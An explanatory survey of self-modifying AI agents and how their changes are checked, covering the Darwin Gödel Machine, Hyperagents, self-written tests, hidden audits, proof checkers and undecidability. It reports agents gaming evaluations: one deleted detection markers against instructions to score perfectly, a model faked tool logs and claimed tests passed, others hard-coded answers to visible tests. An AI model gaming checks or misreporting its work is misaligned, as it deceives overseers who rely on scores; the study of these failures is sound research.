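Self-reference still causes problems when a machine reasons with probabilities. One example is the sentence "the machine gives this sentence a probability below 0.5". A probability below 0.5 makes the sentence true, and any other probability makes it false. If the machine has exact access to its own probabilities, it should therefore give the sentence a probability of 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, which contradicts the probability it gave. In 2013, Paul Christiano and three colleagues proposed a framework in which a machine has access to its own probabilities as precisely as needed, but not exactly. It can then give the sentence a probability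 of 0.5 because it cannot determine whether the exact figure is slightly lower. However, no real computer could run this framework.

Demski and colleagues studied machines that choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and asked when such a machine has no reason to change itself. It is easy to show that a machine has no reason to do so if it plans its response to every possible situation at the start and its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it works inside. For any plan that involves self-modification, another plan leads to the same behaviour without it. But no realistic machine could plan everything in advance.

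A machine that decides one step at a time can have good reasons to change itself. In one example, it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it estimates an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore chooses red, although it would earn more by rewiring itself to choose green every time.

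The team's most realistic theorem therefore assumes such conflicts don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification fixes the response to only one situation, and that the machine knows how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call their results sketches. Even a complete theorem would show only that the machine keeps its present design, which helps only if that design is good.

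Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to statements that a machine hasn't had time to prove or disprove. The usual test of whether probabilities make sense is whether someone who bets according to them can be guaranteed to lose money. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a statement is true, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it is false, is certain to lose 20 cents. But a person who has calculated the billionth digit of π can also win money from one who hasn't, and the loser isn't irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that beliefs not be easy to exploit, where ease depends on how complicated the betting strategy is and how much computing it needs.

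According to Demski and colleagues, the method has useful properties for a system reasoning about itself. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, and an attempt to build a decision rule on it didn't lead to a theorem about when a machine would leave itself unchanged. Even with such a theorem, the machine would have good grounds for confidence in its successors but not the proof that the Gödel machine requires.

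### A proof about one particular change

Because of Löb's theorem, a system cannot guarantee all its future reasoning, but it can still prove that one particular change is good. For example, it might prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same result as the old one in fewer steps. This proof is only about the two routines and does not depend on what the system will prove later. The system can make any number of such changes, with a separate proof for each.

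The obstacle returns when a change affects the part of the system that approves later changes. *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, from an online discussion, considers requiring a proof of safety for every change. The reply is that MIRI's work started from this strategy. To prove that a new approval routine is safe, the old one has to show that everything the new one will accept is safe, which again requires the general step from "provable" to "true". This is the trouble with the strategy, rather than its rejection of some safe changes that have no proof.

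This casts some doubt on one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the changes they justify are real improvements, and the machine can't prove this in general. It could still prove that the faster searcher accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, which should satisfy a designer who already trusts the old searcher.

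### When the benefit depends on the world

Unlike the sorting routine, most useful changes to a real system have effects that depend mainly on the outside world. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that notices at 8 pm that its fridge is empty. The shops close at 8.30, so it should be easy to prove that leaving now is better than planning the perfect route, but the proof needs axioms about the shop's opening hours, the journey and the stock. If the shop has closed early for a holiday, the proof is still valid, but the machine gets no food.

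Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by including probabilities in the axioms, so that the machine proves a statement about expected reward. This is mathematically legitimate, but somebody still has to supply probabilities that fit the world.

Suppose a language-model agent could add a rule to its own instructions to reread every file before editing it. The rule might prevent mistakes or only waste time, depending on the agent's tasks and how the model responds to the new wording. Nobody has axioms from which to prove either outcome. AI systems can now write formal proofs millions of lines long, but they still need axioms to start from.

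Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no general procedure can determine whether a change is an improvement. They also report that developers of working self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proof requirement with statistical estimates or test scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps or discards changes according to their test scores. For AI safety, Hibbard similarly proposed in 2015 that designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure, because ethical properties are so hard to prove.

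## AI agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores well

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that changes its own code and then measures the result on programming problems. It uses these tests where the Gödel machine would need proofs.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine changes itself

The DGM starts with a single coding agent, a Python scaffold around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. At first, the editing tool can only show or overwrite a whole file.

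The system keeps an archive of agents and picks one in each round to be the parent of a new agent. The choice is random, but some agents have better odds. An agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the system hasn't tried much. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so the system picks it about half as often. Once the stronger agent has ten children, its weight is 0.045 and the two are nearly even.

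A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, then chooses what the parent should change. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed and the official tests for that task. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a programmer, and the parent makes the change to its own code.

The new agent first attempts 10 programming tasks to check whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent attempts another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the top two. Testing in stages saves money, since running one agent on 60 tasks costs about $350.

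Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. A low score only makes the system less likely to pick it later. Keeping low-scoring agents was useful because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. In the main experiment, only about 51% of new agents qualified. The rest either didn't run or could no longer edit code.

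### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best comparable open-source agent designed by people solved 51.0% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the share from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from early 2025 and used the models of that time.

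The team also tested versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller set of tasks, on which the full system reached 38.0%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

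Without the archive, the system hardly progressed, since one bad edit held back everything that followed. The second row tests self-improvement. If the improved agents were no better than the original at editing agents, that row should have matched the first. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap is larger than the usual variation between runs. However, the full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as the version with a fixed editor, and some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

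The edits sometimes helped other models too. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot, where o3-mini solved the tasks, helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, a difference of two or three tasks each. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over, but such small differences could easily be due to chance.

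### What people can read in an edit

Every change the DGM makes to itself is a text edit, and the archive records which agent each new agent came from. A person can therefore trace any agent back to the first one, edit by edit, whereas changes to a model's weights leave no readable history.

One edit in the best agent's ancestry added a check on finished work. If the agent has changed no files, or only test files, the scaffold makes it start again, up to a limit of three attempts. The code treats a file as a test if its path begins with "tests/" or "test_", or ends with "_test.py". A careful reader can find a mistake in this rule without running the agent. The path "lib/tests/test_io.py" fits none of these patterns, so the check would accept work that changed only that test file.

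Another edit to an agent's code let it replace a piece of text in a file, as long as the text occurred exactly once. Many later agents descended from this agent. A different agent got a similar editing tool that could change single lines but rejected any edit that greatly altered the first or last three lines of a file. Both rules are clear from the code, but the code doesn't show which tool the language model will use more successfully. The team found that different versions of the same feature could perform very differently.

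The same problem arises with instructions. When finished work fails the check, the scaffold adds a sentence to the next prompt asking the model to change the main source code. The model might fix the problem properly, or it might add a harmless line to a source file, which would also pass the check. Its response depends on its weights and on the problem, neither of which is in the edit. Researchers could measure the effect of deleting the sentence, but only on the problems they tried.

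You also can't tell from the text why a model proposed an edit. The DGM prompts o1 to summarise what went wrong and describe its proposal in detail, so each change has a written rationale. But o1's account, like other written reasoning, may leave out what led to the proposal.

Reading the edits can still rule out some kinds of cheating. o1's input included the official tests, so it could have proposed code that contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits for this and found no sign of it.

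### A perfect score from deleted markers

In another experiment, the team tried to use the DGM to fix a fault in its own agents. When the text it was working from became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account from the company where some of the team worked, explains that such a fake log could mislead the agent later, because the log became part of the text the model was working from and the model went on as if its code had passed.

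To detect this faked tool use, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. If a marker appeared in text the model had written, the model must have been imitating the log. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding faked tool use, and up to one more if the model also used a tool every time the scaffold called the model. The final score was the average over three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

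The system ran for 150 rounds. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. The edits that led to it improved the records of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after two edits. The second edit removed the markers, although the instructions said not to change them. With no markers in the log, the model had none to copy, so the detector found nothing even when the model invented a result.

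The score alone would have made this agent look like the best solution. According to Sakana AI, people caught the problem quickly because the system keeps a traceable record of every change. The record linked the perfect score to two edits, the second of which plainly deletes the lines that write the markers. Because the instruction it broke was about the code itself, reading the edit was enough, and nobody needed to test the agent further or examine the model's activations.

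Reading the edit was not enough to show whether the model meant to cheat. A comment in the edit describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which could be ordinary tidying. The team had also hidden the detector's code from the agent, because cheating was more common when the agent could see it. The model might have guessed how the detector worked or made a careless change that happened to score well, and the system rewards both equally.

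### When the editing procedure can change too

Several parts of the DGM never change, including the weights of its language models, the tests, the rule for choosing parents and the prompt used to request an improvement from o1. That prompt is specific to programming, which limits the system in other fields. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for programming, but an agent that learned to write better poems wouldn't necessarily be better at changing its own code.

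*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes some of these limits. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent's starting instruction is just to modify any part of the code. It chooses what to change without a separate diagnosis by o1, and it can look through all earlier agents and their results to do so.

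The team tried this on programming, where it did about as well as the DGM, and then on two other tasks. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, which scores a simulated robot's movements so that the robot can learn from the scores. The table gives the median of five runs on tasks the agents had not seen. Paper scores are the share of correct predictions, and robot scores measure how well the trained robot performed.

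| Version | Papers | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The agents improved less at judging papers than the rise from 0 to 0.71 suggests, because the starting agent scored 0 only for not putting its answers in the required format. One later agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. Hyperagents did not do significantly better than the DGM that people had adapted by hand, but they did at least as well without anyone adapting them.

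The best evidence that the editing itself improved comes from a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The team froze meta agents that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, then gave them 50 rounds to improve a task agent. Starting from the original task agent, they achieved a median gain of 0.62, compared with 0 for the original meta agent. But when both kinds of hyperagent had 200 rounds and could change freely, they finished at 0.64 and 0.61, not a significant difference. The earlier experience seems to have helped mainly at the start.

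Some of the meta agents' additions are easy to read. They include code that records scores over many generations and notes for later versions. In one run, the meta agents noted that generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and got only 52% right. They attributed this to the previous round's changes, including phrases such as "critical yet fair", and the next version had stricter rules for rejecting papers.

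Such notes are convenient for a human reviewer, but their explanations are only the model's guesses. According to the notes, generation 55 is also more accurate than generation 64, at 63% against 61%, but with around 100 papers that is a difference of about two papers and could be luck. A mistaken note can influence many later edits, so a reviewer now has to consider how an edit will affect future edits as well as the agent's work.

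Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change the tests, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Agents ran in isolated containers with limits on time, memory and network access. The team logged every prompt, edit and result, and published the logs. In a separate experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Their versions did better than random choice but didn't beat the rule that people had written, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

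The paper warns that self-modifying systems could eventually change far faster than people can audit them, which may make safeguards like these impractical.

### Can people still read all the changes?

In these experiments, each run produced at most a few hundred edits, which a small team could read. AI companies now produce far more. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, although they can't yet design a successor without people. This is a looser kind of self-modification than the DGM's because people still direct the work, but Claude is helping to write the code used to build the next Claude.

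LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported that Claude now writes about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's stock-market listing documents. An amended version of the filing puts the share at over 90% of code contributions in September 2026, and states that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer's daily output that took a colleague 10 minutes to read in 2024 would now take over seven and a half hours. The amount of code is a crude measure because some of it may be routine, but reviewers cannot absorb an increase of that size by working a little harder.

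Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported the company's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is less reliable than a count of code contributions.

Anthropic has automated part of its code review. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that a Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code, and that some people already feel human review is becoming a bottleneck.

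Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that people are reading a smaller share of code changes. Most of it concerns pull requests, which are changes that a programmer proposes to a shared project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI increased the number of pull requests. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

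In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of accepted changes by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with about 20% of those by people alone. The person working with the AI may still have read the code carefully. The same study found that projects rarely ignored changes from AI alone, but *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its data received no review. The reviews that did occur came mostly from other AI agents.

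However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The analysis covers only code that somebody reviewed, so the share of changes that get reviewed could still be falling.

The number of changes a contributor submits may affect human review more than whether AI wrote them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research. Among the contributors who submitted the most changes, fewer than 30% of accepted changes had a formal review by another person. But with every contributor weighted equally, changes with and without signs of AI use were reviewed at about the same rate.

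All these studies count reviews and comments, which show that somebody responded to a change but not that they understood it, since a reviewer can approve a thousand lines with one click.

A complete record is useful even when nobody can read all of it, because people can go back to it once something looks wrong. In the marker experiment, a perfect score after two edits was an obvious reason to look. If one edit among thousands in a week had weakened the detector just enough to raise the score slightly, it would also have been in the record, but nobody would have had a particular reason to read it.

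## Who writes the tests that approve a change

If an agent changes itself too often for people to read every edit, developers have to use automatic tests to decide which changes to keep. People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmark tests, and the system couldn't edit them. Many tasks have no ready-made tests, so developers may let an agent write its own. This saves effort, but the agent then controls both its changes and the tests used to approve them.

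### Agents that mark their own work

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how far a model's scores on its own tests can diverge from real performance. They gave language models a weak program for playing an Atari game and some tests for it. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both the program and the tests. The team also ran the final program in 30 hidden games under slightly different conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous action, and never showed the models the results.

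Across seven models and five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden games. GPT-5.5's Pong program scored 1.00 on its own tests but −21 in the hidden games, compared with −20.7 for random play. A Pong game ends when one side has 21 points, so a score of −21 means the program never won a point.

This can happen without any cheating. A model may test only easy situations, or write tests based on the same misunderstanding of the game as the program. Some models never found a useful strategy, while others found one and lost it. In one run of Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, even as its score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Random play gets 1.7 points in Breakout, and a human gets about 30.

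### When good and bad changes look alike

Guo and colleagues used Breakout to try two stricter rules for tests that models write themselves. One rule allowed models only to strengthen their tests, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of the six models did worse on average than with no rule. A model can add hard tests for situations that rarely occur, and a program that beats a trivial one can still be worse than its predecessor.

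There is also a general limit. Let α be the chance of rejecting a good change and β the chance of accepting a bad one. Any rule that uses only evidence the agent can see must satisfy

α + β ≥ 1 − TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently good and bad changes appear to the agent. It is the largest gap between the two in the probability of any observation.

Suppose that 90% of good changes and 80% of bad ones pass the agent's tests, and that the agent has no other evidence. The total variation distance (TV) between the test results for good and bad changes is then 0.1, so the rate of rejecting good changes and the rate of accepting bad ones must add up to at least 0.9. Accepting only the changes that pass reaches this minimum, because it rejects 10% of the good changes and accepts 80% of the bad ones.

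Self-written tests can still be useful despite the bound. If only 5% of bad changes passed, TV would be 0.85 and the errors could add up to as little as 0.15. The agent needs better evidence, because thinking harder about weak evidence doesn't lower the bound.

### An audit the agent cannot see

Guo and colleagues propose a hidden audit called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The model keeps its own tests for debugging, but they no longer decide anything. Instead, a fixed program outside the model's reach plays hidden games with both the current version and the proposed one. If their average scores are b and c, it accepts the new version when

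c ≥ b − max(δ<sub>min</sub>, ρ|b|),

where δ<sub>min</sub> is a fixed allowance and ρ is an allowance relative to the current score. With δ<sub>min</sub> = 1 and ρ = 0.1, for example, a version that scores 20 gives way to any version that scores at least 18. After a rejection, both the program and its tests go back to the previous version. The model learns only whether the audit accepted its change.

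The table gives average final scores in Breakout over three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs. In the last column, the models could also see the audit's scores.

| Model | No rule | Own tests decide | Hidden audit | Audit with visible scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
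| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with the hidden audit than with no rule. This is encouraging, but three runs are very few, and scores varied widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs under the audit were 52 points apart. MiniMax did hardly any better with the audit than with its own tests. In three other games, the audit improved nine of 12 results, left two unchanged and made one slightly worse.

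A smaller Breakout experiment with four models gave every method the same number of proposed changes. The average score was 7.7 with no rule, 13.9 when the model's own tests decided, and 15.4 with the audit. Most of the gain seems to have come from being able to reject a change and keep the old version, regardless of who wrote the tests.

The audit also wrongly accepted one change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the true score from 17.6 to 13.8. The allowance can let small losses build up, since a program's score could fall from 20 to 18 and then to 16.2 without a rejection.

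### Passing the tests on show

People often write the tests but let the agent see its scores so that it can improve. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study, compared such visible scores with hidden ones. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one step of a neural network's calculation on a graphics chip. The agents could see how fast each kernel ran by itself, while the researchers secretly measured whether it also sped up the training of a whole network.

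In 73.8% of cases, the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. The figure was 46.8% for ten problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, where the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. More optimisation made the problem worse. On the kernels, the share of visible successes exceeded the share of real ones by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

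The researchers also asked agents to look for signs that they were exploiting the test. Doing this after every visible improvement reduced the failure rate from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other problems.

The study uses the term "reward hacking" broadly, for all these failures. A kernel can be truly faster on its own, without any trick, and still make no difference to a whole training run.

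*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 larger tasks, from a small parser to an operating system. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden ones varied widely. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests instead of a compiler.

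The gap between visible and hidden test results was smaller for stronger models and tended to be larger for larger programs. Gaps can also arise without any trickery. A C compiler developed with careful human guidance passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted invalid ones, such as one that calls a function with too many inputs. The tests used to develop it had never checked for this.

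Selecting agents by an imperfect score doesn't always make them exploit scores more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own scaffolds. Later agents reward-hacked less on 38 kernel cases that weren't used to select them. The study couldn't identify which edits caused the decrease.

### Letting a proof checker decide

Checking can be much more reliable for mathematical proofs. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents change the prompts, tools and procedures they used to search for proofs in Lean, while a fixed outer program judged the results.

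This program ignores an agent's report of success and has Lean recheck the proof against the original statement of the theorem. It rejects proofs that contain "sorry", a placeholder for an unfinished proof, and any attempt to substitute a different theorem. It runs the agents' code in separate processes and reverts or rejects changes to the files used for judging.

After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1% of 244 problems that the system had never used for selection, compared with 12.7% for the first agent. The benchmark used for selection became harder as the agents improved, and when it was kept fixed instead, the best agent reached 32.0%. These figures come from one run with each type of benchmark, so chance may explain part of the difference. An agent designed by people, using a different language model, had reached 99.2% on the same problems.

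Lean ensures that every proof counted as a success is correct, but it doesn't show whether a new agent is better than an old one, so the system still needs a way to choose a successor. An agent from generation 2 solved 38.9% of the unseen problems, while one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, fewer than the initial agent.

### A contract for every model call

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent will always follow certain rules. A language model writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may call other language models, whose output is unpredictable, so each call has a contract that the output must satisfy.

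Ordinary code checks each output against the contract and calls the model again if the output fails, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt fails, the program uses a fallback that the verifier has already proved will satisfy the contract. For example, if the contract requires a number between 0 and 1 but the model keeps returning 1.7, the fallback returns 1, the nearest permitted number.

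Every output has therefore either passed the check or come from the fallback, so the contract holds whatever the model does. Developers can retrain the model without redoing the proof, because the proof does not depend on the model's weights.

An agent can easily satisfy some contracts without doing anything useful. In one task, an agent adds annotations to a program to help a verifier prove it correct. Earlier agents had cheated by subtly changing the program. The contract forbids this, but the fallback satisfies it by returning the program with nothing added, so the language model still has to supply useful annotations. On this task, SEVerA's agent got 97.0% of programs verified, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative.

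In a simulated airline service, SEVerA's agent broke none of the formal rules on matters such as refunds and bookings, but it completed only 52.6% of the tasks. The guarantee depends on checkers and assumptions that people supply and SEVerA doesn't verify. If the refund checker omits a rule, the agent can break that rule and still satisfy its contract.

### Finding answers faster or finding more of them

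Lu (2026) points out in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that an agent's benchmark score can rise because it finds acceptable answers faster or because it can produce acceptable answers that it couldn't before. Neither improvement guarantees that the agent will do better in actual use.

Lu shows the difference with tiny programs made of logic gates. Eight inputs, each 0 or 1, feed into four gates, which feed into two more, which feed into one. Each of these seven gates can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3<sup>7</sup> = 2,187 possible programs. The searcher has to find the one that matches a hidden table of outputs.

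A searcher that tries one program after another needs 1,094 calls to the checker on average. A searcher that remembers each input on which an attempt failed, and skips any program that would also fail on it, needs only 10.42. Both eventually find all 2,187 programs, so the second is faster but can't solve anything new. It still has to examine the programs it skips, so it saves a much smaller share of the computing than of the calls.

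Permissions do affect what the searcher can solve. If it may change only the four gates nearest the inputs and the rest must be AND, just 81 programs are possible. More searching can't help if none of the permitted programs works, as can happen in a version with four inputs. If the program must output 1 when the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the gate for the last two inputs receives two zeros, and AND, OR and XOR all give 0. The final AND gate then gives 0, so no permitted program works.

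For someone reviewing a self-modifying system, a change to its permissions matters more than a faster search. A faster search may find a bad solution sooner, but only one that the old permissions already allowed.

### How tests wear out

Deciding whether a successor will do better in use is partly a matter of statistics. Lu gives a rule that uses m new tasks. Both versions attempt every task, and each task gives a difference in score between −1 and 1. The system approves the successor if the average difference is greater than

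τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m),

where τ is the gain required, b allows for differences between the tests and real use, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a wrong approval. If τ and b are 0 and δ is 5%, the average must exceed 0.61 with 16 tasks or 0.24 with 100.

Approving an average gain of two percentage points takes about 15,000 tasks. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of roughly $350 for 60 tasks, running one version on all of them would cost about $87,000. The rule is deliberately cautious, and a sharper statistical test might need far fewer tasks when scores vary little. But to keep the total risk at 5% over 80 proposals, each approval would need about two and a half times as many tasks.

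Extra tasks don't help if the tests measure the wrong thing. If the tests always favour a worse version, adding tasks only makes the mistake look more certain. The test results alone also can't show how large b should be.

The tasks also have to be new each time, even if the agent never sees them. In Lu's hypothetical audit, one of ten tasks is secretly chosen as the test, and each of ten proposals can solve a different task. The first proposal has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. If the audit rejects the first nine, the tenth is certain to pass, although it is no better than the others. Guo and colleagues' audit reduces this leakage by returning only "accept" or "reject", but every answer still reveals some information about the hidden tasks. A system that runs for months would need a steady supply of new hidden tasks, or some other argument that its old ones still work.

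*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires fresh reference data after each adopted change. Its rule approves a change if it helps enough on tasks the current agent fails and has little effect on tasks the agent already does well. The rule stops approving changes as the agent nears a perfect score. Suppose an agent has an average score of 95% and fails 5% of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the rest. Under the rule, this counts as a possible loss of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points overall. Since the agent can gain at most 5 points, even a small measurement error prevents any approval. Measuring the actual losses from each candidate change allows some further progress, but the remaining gains are small and take more tests to confirm.

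### Does something have to stay out of reach?

Guo and colleagues conclude that an agent that writes its own tests also needs some outside check. Their experiments make this a sensible precaution, but their bound doesn't prove it, because the bound requires only evidence that distinguishes good changes from bad ones, whatever its source. A self-written test that played the game under realistic conditions could provide that evidence. Having someone else write the tests isn't enough either, since SpecBench's agents passed visible tests they hadn't written but did badly on hidden ones.

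The fixed part can also be fairly small. The Lean agents did better when their benchmark changed along with them, although the proof checker and the rules for changing the benchmark stayed fixed. Li and colleagues contrast their system with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which also lets its evaluators evolve because some tasks have no fixed right answer.

A stronger argument for a trusted core is that scores lose their meaning if the system can change the standard. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that deleted the markers got a perfect score without solving the problem. Lu proves that if an agent can't tell which of two incompatible goals applies, it can guarantee that it won't give a wrong answer only by giving none. So a person may also have to state the goal, though not necessarily supervise every change afterwards.

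*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) shows what a trusted core can involve. L3M is an Amazon system, written largely in Lean, that lets agents add tools to themselves without gaining new permissions. Its users still have to trust Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, several other programs, the model provider's interface and the person who grants permissions. Lean has checked theorems about individual safeguards, but nobody has proved the whole system safe.

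The restrictions also make agents less capable. Eisenach and colleagues tested L3M on 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. The agent solved 41.7% of them in up to three attempts when it had a command shell and no review, but only 27.0% when it was limited to tools whose effects the system could undo or limit in advance. The success rate barely changed when a second model reviewed the shell commands, but this required about 85% more model calls.

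An agent could next try to improve L3M's own code. If a change breaks one of the theorems, the code won't compile, but the agent could make it compile by also weakening the theorem. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the theorems and the evaluation criteria.

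## What no general checking procedure can decide

Proof checkers, hidden audits and human reviewers judge changes one at a time, and all of them sometimes reject good ones. Nobody can write a program that reads any other program and always answers correctly whether it is safe, though having one would make self-modifying systems much easier to manage. The proof of this is short, but people often draw conclusions it doesn't support.

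### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

Suppose an algorithm D could always tell whether a given program would stop on a given input. D could then be used to write a program G that takes a program's text as input and checks whether that program would stop if it received its own text. G loops forever if D answers that the program would stop, and stops if D answers that it would run forever. When G receives its own text, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so no such D can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel, and an author who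 looks up the prediction and makes sure it is wrong.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. But no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If such a procedure existed, people could run it alongside the program until either the program stopped or the procedure confirmed that it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

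A property of programs is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether a given program has it. A property is confirmable if some algorithm eventually answers yes for every program that has it and, for every other program, either answers no or runs forever. Stopping is confirmable but not decidable, and running forever is not even confirmable.

### From stopping to safety

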